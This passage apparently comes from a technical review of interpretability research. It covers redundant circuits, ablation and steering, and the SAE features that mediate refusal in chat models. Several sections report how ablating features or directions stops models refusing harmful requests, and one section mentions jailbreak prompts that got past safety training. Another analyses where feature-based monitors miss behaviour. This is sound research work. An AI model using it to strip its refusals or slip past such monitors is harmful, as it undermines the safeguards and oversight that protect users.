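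| all three | 31.2% |

The intact model needs any two of the three connections, so no single one is indispensable. But the chain on its own needs all three, because removing any link separates the input from the output. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the model can make up for one missing connection, not that the circuit contains a dispensable part. Removing a second connection causes a sharp drop even though the first removal already broke the chain, so the extra damage must come through other routes that use the same connections.

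The chain may not even choose the name the way the full model does. Wang and colleagues found that the chain's attention head normally lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the chain, the head receives nothing that would direct its attention to particular words, so it could attend to all the words equally and lower the repeated name's score twice, once for each time it appears. That would leave the other name with the higher score.

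When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three connections, the search found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the prompts into those where the right answer is the first name in the sentence and those where it is the second. A circuit for either group could choose a name by its position without detecting which name is repeated, so these circuits don't show that the model has another way of doing the original task.

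They do suggest that monotonicity fails. Without the three connections, the full model's accuracy is 31.2 per cent, so it can't exceed about 62 per cent on either half of the prompts. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the small circuits that lack those connections as highly functional on their halves, so removing further connections must restore the behaviour.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's accuracy. The theorem rests on three main assumptions.

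1. The effects of connections on the output approximately add up.
2. There are two sets of connections with little overlap whose total effects on each logit differ by at most δ.
3. The model's top answer always leads by at least γ, and reducing the model to a circuit changes each logit by at most δ, which is less than γ/2.

The third assumption already guarantees that accuracy stays the same. The top answer's score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ, so a lead of at least γ − 2δ remains. The second assumption is that two different circuits exist, so the theorem assumes both parts of its conclusion.

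In the proof, the second assumption is meant to follow from a counting argument. Suppose we round every circuit's effects to the nearest point on a grid. If there are more circuits than grid points, at least two circuits must share a point. With enough circuits, at least two that share a point must also have little overlap.

But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of output scores. The proof's simplified version of GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable contributions, which gives fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. With one score per prompt and only two grid values per score, 156 prompts already give 2¹⁵⁶ grid points, so the argument can't guarantee that two circuits share a grid point on 156 or more prompts. Two circuits that do share one have similar scores, but both could differ from the full model. The evidence that real models contain accurate circuits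 with little overlap therefore comes from the searches rather than the theorem.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits can contain different connections and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then reads the first five words again and has to predict the target.

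The researchers ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture. They ran three searches for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger, and circuits for different bands contained different connections. Based on overlap alone, the models seemed to copy rare and common words in different ways.

Further tests didn't support this. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved accuracy on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between bands, which suggests that the models represent rare and common words in the same way for this task. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that when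 several connections can replace one another, the search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the input determine which.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. The copying result is still limited, because the experiment could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, and didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

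The way researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the connections the search selected. In the copying study, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also make the circuits found by Chen and colleagues look much more alike, since those circuits share many components.

Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as competing mechanisms, but low overlap in connections doesn't establish that they are. A better test would be to exchange activations between two circuits and check whether each still outputs the right name.

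### Deleting a circuit and searching again

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a direct search for a backup circuit. The task was to prefer a person after a phrase such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers deleted the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 and repeated the search on the remaining connections. In a second version, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

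| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections in the first circuit | 1,342 | 16,806 | 4,992 | 12,017 |
| Best new circuit after deleting the first | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Best new circuit after deleting the top 20 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| Whole remaining model without the top 20 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.015 |

The last three rows give faithfulness scores, where 1 would match the full model. No new circuit scored close to 1. Removing the top 20 also did much more damage than removing any other group of 20 the researchers tested.

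But the last row shows that the second search was unlikely to succeed. If monotonicity holds, no circuit within the remainder can perform better than the whole remainder. The second search therefore adds little to the first ablation, unless some of the remaining connections make the answer less likely.

A failed search also doesn't rule out alternatives that share a few connections with the first circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in this study. If several routes start with that connection and separate later, deleting it disables all of them.

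This can explain why the two kinds of search seem to disagree. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two circuits for choosing a name, the rest of GPT-2 small was right only about 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Deleting one circuit and searching again would probably have failed on that task too, yet the overlap penalty produced 20 accurate circuits. The penalty lets new circuits reuse indispensable connections, whereas deletion removes every connection in the first circuit.

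The animacy study also acknowledges that a backup might appear with different prompts or a different measure of success, or might need a much larger set of connections. Three searches on different samples of prompts returned nearly the same circuit, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, but they all used the same ranking method, which isn't designed to look for alternatives. By contrast, Chen and colleagues used random starting points and found overlaps of about 20 per cent without a penalty.

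A more informative test would first measure whether the whole remaining model still performs the task. If it does, the researcher can search again to find out how. If it doesn't, the researcher can restore a few of the deleted connections at a time and search again whenever the behaviour returns. As in conditional co-ablation, the researcher must measure the candidates again after each deletion.

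### Why training might produce redundancy

Gradient descent, the usual training method, may spread a useful signal over several components. Suppose two components receive the same signal and the margin depends on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and both weights have the same effect, so they change by the same amount. If they start near zero and the sum has to reach 6, each ends near 3. Many training methods also penalise the squares of the weights, which favours an even split, since 3² + 3² is 18 and 6² + 0² is 36.

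This outcome occurs when the two components receive the same signal and each contributes through a single weight. If each contribution is instead the product of two equal weights, its growth rate is proportional to its current size. Contributions that start at 0.05 and 0.01 then end at 5 and 1, so the first component supplies most of the signal.

Spreading a signal across components creates redundancy only if the remaining signal is strong enough for the behaviour when a component is removed. Language-model training keeps rewarding a higher probability for the right word even when that word is already the top choice, so it could make the total signal much stronger than the answer requires. This surplus doesn't explain why some backups become more active after an ablation.

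Bayat Makou and colleagues also link redundancy to earlier work by Bushnaq and colleagues, who showed that networks with different parameters can achieve the same loss. Those networks are different solutions that training might reach, whereas a redundant circuit is an alternative within one trained network.

The toy networks of Méloux and colleagues provide some evidence that spare capacity affects how many valid explanations a network has. Larger networks had more valid circuits, but they also have more possible circuits. A better comparison is to keep the hidden layers the same size and train the network to compute more logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates increased from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond that.

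## The features behind refusal, a worked example

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Several research groups have looked for the features behind this behaviour, and they disagree about how many it depends on.

### One direction, many features

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. The direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Removing the activations' component along this direction stopped models from refusing, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too. Studies from 2025 complicated this account by finding that several directions mediate refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal (cited in Khindkar and Povarova, 2026, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*).

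Even if one direction controls refusal, it can correspond to many SAE features. Averaging the SAE formula h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + e over the harmful prompts and subtracting its average over the harmless ones gives the refusal direction:

r = Σ Δᵢdᵢ + Δe

Δᵢ is the difference in feature i's average strength between the two sets of prompts, and Δe is the difference in the average reconstruction error. Every feature that is more active on one set than on the other contributes to r. One might represent weapons, another fraud and a third an apologetic tone. An edit along r affects all these contributions at once, whereas removing one feature removes only that feature's contribution. This differs from splitting because the features can point in quite different directions.

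In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much of the refusal direction such features can account for in the chat model Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the SAE features at one layer by their similarity to that direction. The part of the direction that the top 400 features can reproduce is 0.68 times as long as the whole, and for the top 1,600 it is 0.84 times as long. But the model's activations have only 3,584 dimensions, so 400 random directions would reach about 0.33 and 1,600 about 0.67. The top 1,600 features therefore do only moderately better than chance.

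### Small sets for single prompts

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they selected 20 features that were similar to the refusal direction and had large estimated effects. Intervening on these 20 was enough to change many refusals. Because the intervention reversed the features' contributions instead of removing them, it shows that the features can control the reply, but not that the model would stop refusing without them.

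They then averaged over prompts to make one set of features for each of seven kinds of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were in all seven sets. Intervening on these shared features changed more refusals than intervening on the features specific to one kind of harm, even on prompts about that harm. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the shared features are closely tied to refusal itself and the specific ones represent harmful content.

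The refusal features depend partly on the harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Reversing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama.

This chain complicates the comparison between the groups. When the researchers tested one group, they held the other at its original values. If the harm features work mainly by activating the refusal features, holding the refusal features fixed blocks the main way the harm features affect the reply and makes them look unimportant. Refusal could still depend on both groups, since the model has to detect the harm before it can act on it.

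A feature in all seven sets may not be indispensable either. Each set is the top 20 features in a ranking, not a minimal preserving set, and the experiment tested the shared features as a group.

### What a pooled count measures

Several of the same researchers report far larger numbers for the same two models in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), with 2,538 critical features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. They searched for a separate set of features for each of 861 harmful prompts, then pooled the sets.

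A pooled count can be much larger than the number of features any one refusal depends on. Suppose each of the 861 prompts depends on one shared feature and two of its own. Each prompt's set then has three features, but the pooled count is 1,723. The count would be the same if every prompt depended on all 1,723. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know the size of each prompt's set and how many sets each feature belongs to.

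The counts also depend on how many candidates the search considered. In Llama, the search took 10 candidates from each layer. The features listed in the paper come from 11 layers, which would make 110 candidates in all. That matches the number of critical features, so every candidate appears to have counted as critical for at least one prompt. In Gemma, the search allowed up to 200 candidates per layer, or about 2,800 in all by the same calculation, and 2,538 of these counted as critical. The difference between 2,538 and 110 is therefore due more to the search than to the models.

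Prakash and colleagues describe the sets as minimal, but the search tested features in small random blocks, so one influential feature could keep its whole block in the set. They ran the search three times and kept only the features that were in the set all three times, which should remove many of the features that were kept only because of their block. This would also remove interchangeable features if each run happened to keep a different one.

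The selected features matter for refusal. Ablating an equal number of random active features changed no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma. But in Llama the selected features also matter for predicting general text. Ablating them raised average prediction error (cross-entropy) on such text from 2.46 to 3.35, compared with a rise from 3.40 to 3.55 in Gemma.

A further search found a second group of features in Llama. Ablating only this group changed 330 of 372 refusals, apparently the same ones that the first group's active features could change alone. Where ablating either group is enough, no feature is indispensable to the intervention. The groups look more like successive steps in one mechanism for refusing than two independent mechanisms, because ablating the second group switched off 12 per cent of the active features in the first and reduced the activity of the rest by 81 per cent.

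### Silent features that counted as critical

Of the critical features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Leaving them out of the ablation reduced the number of refusals that changed from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama.

Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, so these features must have been active at some point during the ablated runs. Prakash and colleagues infer that the features are dormant backups and call this "the only plausible explanation".

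There are at least three other possible explanations. The features could be active in the intact model at token positions that the check didn't cover. They could also become active only while the model writes its reply. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) describes features that are inactive throughout the prompt but act during generation. Or the ablation could push the activations into an unusual state, and some features could respond to that state without being backups for refusal.

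Prakash and colleagues ran a follow-up test, but its design makes it hard to interpret. As they describe it, they first ablated only the silent features and discarded the prompts where this had no effect. Removing only a dormant backup has no effect, so this rule discards the prompts that best fit their explanation and keeps those where the supposedly silent features already affect the intact model.

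On the remaining prompts, they ablated the active features and recorded where the silent ones switched on. In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features switched on at special tokens of the chat format, about 97 per cent of them at the marker that opens the text. In Gemma, the activity was spread over many tokens, and the opening marker had the largest share, 16 per cent.

The opening marker can't carry information about the request because, in these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A feature that switches on there is therefore responding to the ablation, not to the harmful content.

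It could still influence the reply, because later tokens can attend to the marker. When the researchers forced such features to be active at that position in Gemma, the model sometimes described harmless topics such as meditation as harmful, or declined to discuss them. This shows that strong activity there can push the model towards refusal, but it doesn't show that the weaker activity after an ablation does the same.

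Measurements at the marker are also unreliable. Yeo and colleagues excluded it from their study because its activations are abnormally large. Luo and colleagues report a more general problem with the Llama SAEs. The version of the software library they used didn't apply the correct threshold and scaling, which distorts feature activity unless the researcher corrects it by hand. Prakash and colleagues used the same library, so it would be worth rechecking which of their features were really inactive.

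A researcher could test for backups directly by ablating the active features and then blocking the silent ones one position at a time, including positions in the reply. If the silent features are backups for refusal, blocking them at positions after the harmful request should affect refusal, while blocking other silent features at the same positions should not.

### Does any single feature matter?

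Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about single features. Luo and colleagues ablated the top-ranked features in Gemma-2-9B one at a time. No single ablation changed more than 4 per cent of refusals, and the average was below 0.2 per cent, or less than one prompt in 480. Ablating 800 of these features together changed 15 to 17 per cent, while ablating 1,600 random features changed about 1.5 per cent.

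The paper attributes the effect to a stable group of features, because 671 features appeared in the top 800 for all three sets of prompts it compared. But it ranked the features by their similarity to the refusal direction, so the lists would overlap whenever that direction stayed stable across the prompt sets. The overlap therefore doesn't show that all 671 features contribute to refusal.

Swain and Dutta found single features that changed up to 82.5 per cent of refusals in a model with four billion parameters and up to 53.8 per cent in one with eight billion. Their features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input.

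| | Luo and colleagues | Swain and Dutta |
|---|---|---|
| Models | one chat model, 9 billion parameters | five models, 1 to 8 billion parameters, two without chat training |
| Features | SAE features of the running total | transcoder features of MLP blocks |
| Layers | one middle layer | all layers, with most selected features in late ones |
| Selection | similarity to the refusal direction | more activity on refused prompts than on benign ones |
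| Prompts counted | all refused prompts in the test set | up to 100 refused prompts on which the feature is active |
| What counts as a change | a reply that is coherent and that a safety classifier rates unsafe | a reply that a language model labels as harmful compliance |
| Largest effect of one feature | 4% | 54% to 83%, depending on the model |

The choice of prompts alone could produce a large gap between the reported effects. Suppose a feature is active on 5 per cent of refused prompts, and ablating it changes the reply on 80 per cent of those. Swain and Dutta would report an effect of 80 per cent, while Luo and colleagues would report 4 per cent. Some features may be specialised in this way. In Gemma-2-2B, Swain and Dutta found that features that appeared to have narrow roles, such as responding to requests for confidential information, tended to have larger effects than broad ones.

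But this can't explain every case, because one of the strongest features in Gemma-2-2B was active on 69 per cent of refused prompts. If its effect of 81 per cent holds across those prompts, ablating it would change more than half of all refusals. The same feature was active on 41 per cent of benign prompts, so it may do something the model needs for many kinds of text.

It is also unclear what counts as a refusal in this model, because Swain and Dutta used the version without chat training. In several of their examples, the model continues the prompt with loosely related text both before and after the ablation, so a change of label in these cases needn't mean that it has stopped refusing.

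Luo and colleagues found a related problem in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. After a large ablation, one classifier rated 48 per cent of the replies unsafe, while a second rated only 1 per cent as doing what the user asked. Swain and Dutta report that three language models agreed on at least 93.6 per cent of their compliance labels, but agreement between similar judges wouldn't reveal an error they share.

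They also call a feature validated if ablating it changes at least one refusal. If labels changed by chance on 1 per cent of prompts, about 63 per cent of features tested on 100 prompts each would pass. But a chance rate of 1 per cent couldn't produce effects of 50 or 80 per cent.

The choice of layers and the selection method could also matter. Luo and colleagues found that the effect of ablating 800 features rose from 7.5 per cent at the earliest layer they tested to 29 per cent at the latest, so single features may also have larger effects in late layers. Luo and colleagues' ranking could also miss some of the features that Swain and Dutta found. In Qwen3-8B, the features that scored highest on Swain and Dutta's measure tended to point away from the refusal direction, but this comparison covered only ten features.

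Model size is a weaker explanation. The largest effect of any single feature was lower in the eight-billion-parameter model than in the four smaller ones, and Swain and Dutta suggest that better-trained models spread refusal over more features. But a fall from 54 per cent at eight billion parameters to 4 per cent at nine billion would be abrupt for such a small increase in size.

The two results imply different structures. If ablating any one of several features stops the same refusal, each feature is indispensable to it, like each input to an AND gate. Swain and Dutta also tested 182 prompts that the model had stopped refusing after a rewording. Restoring one feature to its activity before the rewording brought the refusal back in only 27, which fits this structure.

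The results from Luo and colleagues suggest instead that a model can still refuse without any one feature. Each feature may still contribute to refusal, since a yes-or-no measure misses any weakening too small to change the reply.

Researchers could test these accounts against each other on a single chat model. They would ablate the top features from both methods one at a time, along with random features that are equally active, and report the effects both on all refused prompts and on those where the feature is active. They would use both kinds of classifier and a graded measure of the tendency to refuse. If the choice of prompts explains the conflict, features selected by Luo and colleagues' method should have large effects where they are active. If general disruption explains it, the random features should have large effects too. If the layer or ranking explains it, only the features selected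 by Swain and Dutta's method should have large effects.

### Different kinds of refusal

Whether a feature is indispensable or redundant can also depend on what the model is refusing. Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the user doesn't see. They used the same model and layer as Luo and colleagues. For each kind of request, they selected 250 SAE features that were more active on it than on ordinary questions.

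| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of system-prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 250 linked to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 linked to system-prompt questions | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect on either. Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 prompts, so a difference of 5 percentage points may come from a single reply.

The fall to 35 per cent is partly a change of wording. These figures come from a classifier that detects typical phrases. When a language model judged the same replies, outright refusals fell from 65 to 40 per cent, but evasive answers rose from 35 to 50 per cent. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by only 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.55. For harmful requests, removing the first group raised compliance by 0.85, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.50, which is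 stronger evidence that these features affect the decision to refuse.

In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful content while the model responded to questions about its system prompt. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. A feature could therefore be important to how a model phrases a refusal without being needed for the refusal itself.

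Khindkar and Povarova think the two kinds of refusal have separate circuits. But at a later layer, removing the features linked to harmful requests also raised compliance on system-prompt questions by 0.65 points (interval 0.05 to 1.35). This result would also fit two separate detectors that feed a shared refusal stage, similar to the structure Yeo and colleagues describe for different kinds of harm.

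In either case, a feature could be indispensable to refusing harmful requests but irrelevant to refusing questions about the system prompt. If a test used equal numbers of each, half the refusals would survive the feature's removal, and the feature might be classified as dispensable. This experiment doesn't identify any such feature, because it removed 250 at a time. Finding one would require removing features individually and reporting the results separately for each kind of request.

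## Choosing an intervention and judging its result

Someone who wants to edit or monitor a behaviour often starts with one promising feature. They remove it, or steer with it by adding its direction to the activations, and see what changes. Each possible result has several explanations, so the next test should distinguish between them.

| Result | What could explain it | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
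| Removing the feature has no effect | It is irrelevant, inactive on these prompts or redundant, or the measure is too coarse | Check where it is active, measure the margin, and remove it again with other features already missing |
| Removing it ends the behaviour | The behaviour needs it, the model needs it for almost everything, or the replacement value did the damage | Use its value from a similar prompt, and measure unrelated tasks |
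| Only removing it with others has an effect | The features are substitutes, backups or surplus, or the larger intervention did more general damage | Remove every subset, and remove other groups that change the activations by the same amount |
| Steering works but removal doesn't | The feature is redundant or normally inactive, or the steering was much stronger than its normal activity | Check its activity when the behaviour occurs naturally, steer at normal strengths, and remove it with similar features |

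Even a large, consistent effect from removing one feature can mislead. In the capital-city experiment, Yavuz found that removing the same neuron did the most damage on all ten questions, even with the two options swapped, and again on ten new questions. But the group containing this neuron showed no sign of carrying either the city or the letter of the answer, so the effect may not be evidence of how the model recalls capitals.

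### Why removal and steering can disagree

In the five-feature example, removing B changes nothing, because C and D remain. But adding B produces the answer on a prompt where A is present and B, C and D are missing. Steering can therefore show the influence of a redundant feature when removal does not. It can also miss an indispensable one, since adding A does nothing on a prompt where B, C and D are missing.

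The two tests can disagree without any redundancy. Suppose the margin rises by g points for each unit of a feature's activation, and the feature has activation z on the prompt. Then

change from removal = −zg

change from steering = αg

where α is the amount added. If z is 0, removal has no effect, however strongly steering works. If z is 1 and α is 20, steering has 20 times the effect of removal, although no other feature compensates.

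Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature, which may be inactive whenever the behaviour occurs without steering. It also doesn't prove that the model needs the feature. For example, the model can produce the answer without B, even though steering with B can produce it too.

### Features that change who is speaking

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that distinguish three ways the chat model Gemma-3-4B writes: as the default assistant, as an assigned persona such as a janitor or a talking dog, and as the author of a story. They report that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, but they give no counts.

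Ablating a feature might fail to reveal its role in a behaviour for two reasons. Feature splitting may leave other SAE features carrying the same information, and the model can also read that information from several tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but the ablation result doesn't show which applies. Removing similar features together, at all the relevant tokens, would test both explanations.

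Danilov and colleagues chose steering instead. They added or subtracted twice the feature's peak activation at every token. The two directions of steering and the three ways of writing made six test conditions, and they generated 12 replies in each, or 72 per feature. A feature passed if, in at least two conditions, a language model judged that at least 10 of the 12 replies showed a consistent effect.

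Some results show that steering a feature can have an effect very different from the feature's role in normal use. Steering four features in an early layer made the assistant break in and comment on how it would play the persona or write the story, but these features weren't mainly active when the model wrote as the assistant. One was active on every request for a story and almost inactive elsewhere.

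Passing the steering test is also weak evidence that a feature has a distinct role, because 86 of 150 random directions passed it too. Their effects were mostly incoherent, and none brought out the assistant. At the rate seen among the selected features in each layer, three or four of the 86 would have done so. The control therefore gives moderate support to the claim that such effects are specific to the selected features.

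Testing only one steering strength can also mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. They had labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Subtracting 500 units of the feature's direction lowered this to 72.9 per cent, as the label suggests. But adding 500 units lowered it even more, to 34.4 per cent, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. A researcher who tried only the positive direction might have concluded that the feature suppresses disclaimers.

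### Steering with three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared one feature with three, which they had labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The directions of the three features were dissimilar, with cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.24. The prompts asked for a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. The researchers counted replies that contained "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy".

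| Features added | Coefficient of each | Length of the combined push | Replies with these words | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| philosophy of mind | 500 | 500 | 0% | 0.92 |
| philosophy of mind | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6% | 0.39 |
| all three | 500 | about 955 | 88.9% | 0.35 |

(Word diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to replies without steering.)

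When the coefficients are equal, the three features together have a large effect and the single feature has none. But adding three directions also changes the activations more than adding one. When the single feature changes the activations by a similar amount, it also has an effect, and the effect of the three features is 1.6 times as large.

Even that gap may not come from the combination, because the control used only one of the three features, and some single features can do what this one could not. A feature outside the trio, with a label about humans creating art, put philosophical words into at least 35 of 36 replies to the same practical prompts when steered alone with a coefficient of 500. That count used a longer list of eight words, but the "philosophy of mind" feature at 500 still put none of those words into any reply. Steering each member of the trio alone with a push of 955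 would show whether combining them adds anything.

The evidence from the other two models is mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, adding three features with a coefficient of 200 made 58.3 per cent of practical replies break down, mostly into repetition, while adding one of them with the same coefficient broke none. With a coefficient of 400, that one feature broke 38.9 per cent, though this push was slightly longer than the three features' combined push of 345. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three features broke 5 of 24 replies, and subtracting one with a push of the same length broke 3 of 24. Adding features to Llama gave clearer support for a joint effect, because word diversity fell to 0.42 with three features and only to 0.79 with one.

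The most distinctive result came from subtracting the Qwen trio. Some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes in place of ingredients and quantities. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 1 of 90 for the single feature at a similar distortion and 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The comparison with the single feature is the weakest of the three, because its confidence interval overlaps slightly with the trio's. The researchers also subtracted five other trios, matched in length and dissimilarity, and found no such codes in 360 replies, so the codes are specific to the original trio. The other trios still broke between 8.3 and 54.2 per cent of replies in other ways, compared with 4.2 per cent for the original.

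Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for filling a reply with sensible content. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because subtracting a fixed amount of a feature isn't the same as removing it. They chose these features because they were more active on introspective prompts than on practical ones, so subtracting 500 units on a recipe prompt can take away far more than a feature contributes there and leave the activations in a state that never normally occurs. Setting the three features to zero, alone and in every combination, would test whether the model needs them to write recipes.

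### The cost of acting on many features

A larger intervention can damage the text in ways that a standard check misses. The check in the steering study flagged replies that were very short, repeated a word six times in a row or contained a long run of one character. When all three Qwen features had a coefficient of 500, it flagged none of the practical replies. Yet every one of them repeated phrases or had a very limited vocabulary, and word diversity was about a third of normal.

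Another common check is how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This check can favour damaged text, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used both checks to screen 50 features for a coherent change of style, with rules fixed in advance. One feature passed, but steering with it produced replies that repeated the same few words, separated by commas.

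Word diversity detects this, but it can miss other failures. One of the matched trios had above-normal diversity (1.17), even though more than half of its replies broke down. Judging what an intervention has done to the text therefore requires several measures and reading some of the replies.

Damage can also spread to other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how well one fixed circuit serves a whole task. For each example, the researchers took the 10 per cent of units with the highest estimated effects, then formed the task's circuit from those that appeared in at least half of the examples. A circuit is *consistent* if it covers most of each example's units, and *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. The table gives the consistency of the circuits from two discovery methods.

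| Units | Typical share of an example's units in the task circuit |
|---|---|
| attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% |
| neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% |

Removing one fixed set of units therefore involves a trade-off. The same heads and blocks recur across examples, but removing them harms other tasks almost as much as the target task. Removing neurons is more selective, but a fixed set includes very few of the neurons with the largest estimated effects on any one example.

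SAE features face the same trade-off, at least in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where the researchers tested them. Circuits made of SAE features averaged 226 features and were about as specific as those made of neurons, though somewhat more consistent. When the researchers removed a task's own SAE features, addition lost all of its accuracy and three multiple-choice tasks lost 55 to 72 per cent of theirs. These four tasks still lost 26 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed another task's features instead. An edit aimed at one ability could therefore remove more than a quarter of the model's performance on another, so an evaluation has to include unrelated tasks.

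### Reading a null result

If removing some features has no effect, other features may be able to produce the behaviour without them, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied four cases where a prompt had got past a chat model's safety training. Removing the top three features did not prevent the unsafe result in any of the four. The researchers infer that the mechanism is spread over many pathways, but removing three irrelevant features would have had the same result. Four cases are also too few to rule out a partial effect, because an edit that works a quarter of the time would fail in all four 32 per cent of the time.

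A larger test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has the same ambiguity. The task is to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing the 256 SAE features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top 10 per cent of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the 256 shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

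That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't rule out redundancy. Each example's own set had more than 1,000 features and typically included many of the shared ones. The shared features could help select the name even if the others can do it without them. Removing each example's own features *except* the shared ones would help settle this. If the model still gives the same answer, the shared features can sustain it without the others. If the answer changes, the shared features can't replace the others, which supports the researchers' explanation.

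More generally, a researcher can follow up a null result in three steps.

1. Remove the whole candidate pool. If the behaviour survives, the pool doesn't contain a breaking set, and the search needs other features, layers or tokens.
2. If the behaviour ends, restore features until it returns, and reduce the restored set to a minimal one.
3. Repeat with different restoration orders, and check whether the feature under study ever belongs to a minimal set.

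In the five-feature example, this search eventually finds {A,B}, so B is redundant rather than irrelevant. E never appears in a minimal set. In a large pool the search won't reach every minimal set, so a feature's absence from the sets it finds is only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. In that case, the researcher can restore the feature directly in runs where its likely substitutes are missing.

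### Monitoring one feature

A monitor on a single feature catches every case of a behaviour only if the behaviour doesn't occur without that feature. This is true of an indispensable feature but not of a redundant one. In the five-feature example, a monitor on B would miss every case where C or D produces the answer without B. A monitor on A would miss none, but it would raise false alarms whenever A is present without B, C or D.

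Danilov and colleagues' measurements suggest how a monitor would perform, though they didn't build one. They identified two features, 4360 and 133, associated with writing immersively as a character instead of as a detached assistant. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token.

| What the model is doing | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
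| answering as the default assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| playing an English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| playing one of the other three personas | 90.8 to 100% | 97.5 to 100% |
| writing a story on request | 100% | 100% |
| continuing a story opening | 20.5% | 100% |

A monitor on feature 4360 would work well except when a user supplied the opening of a story, where it would miss about four in five samples. A monitor on feature 133 would miss more than half of the samples with the English teacher. A monitor that triggers on either feature would catch at least 97.5 per cent of samples in every persona and story setting, but it would also trigger on 8 to 12 per cent of the assistant samples. Not all of those would be false alarms, because the assistant sometimes became theatrical when users were emotional or playful.

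The gaps appear only because the study included several personas and both kinds of story prompt. A developer who tested feature 4360 only on requested stories would have measured a detection rate of 100 per cent. The test set for a monitor should therefore include different ways of producing the behaviour, as well as many prompts of the same kind. Removing the monitored feature is also a useful test, because if the behaviour continues, the monitor can miss it whenever the feature is inactive.

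### Claims that a capability is gone

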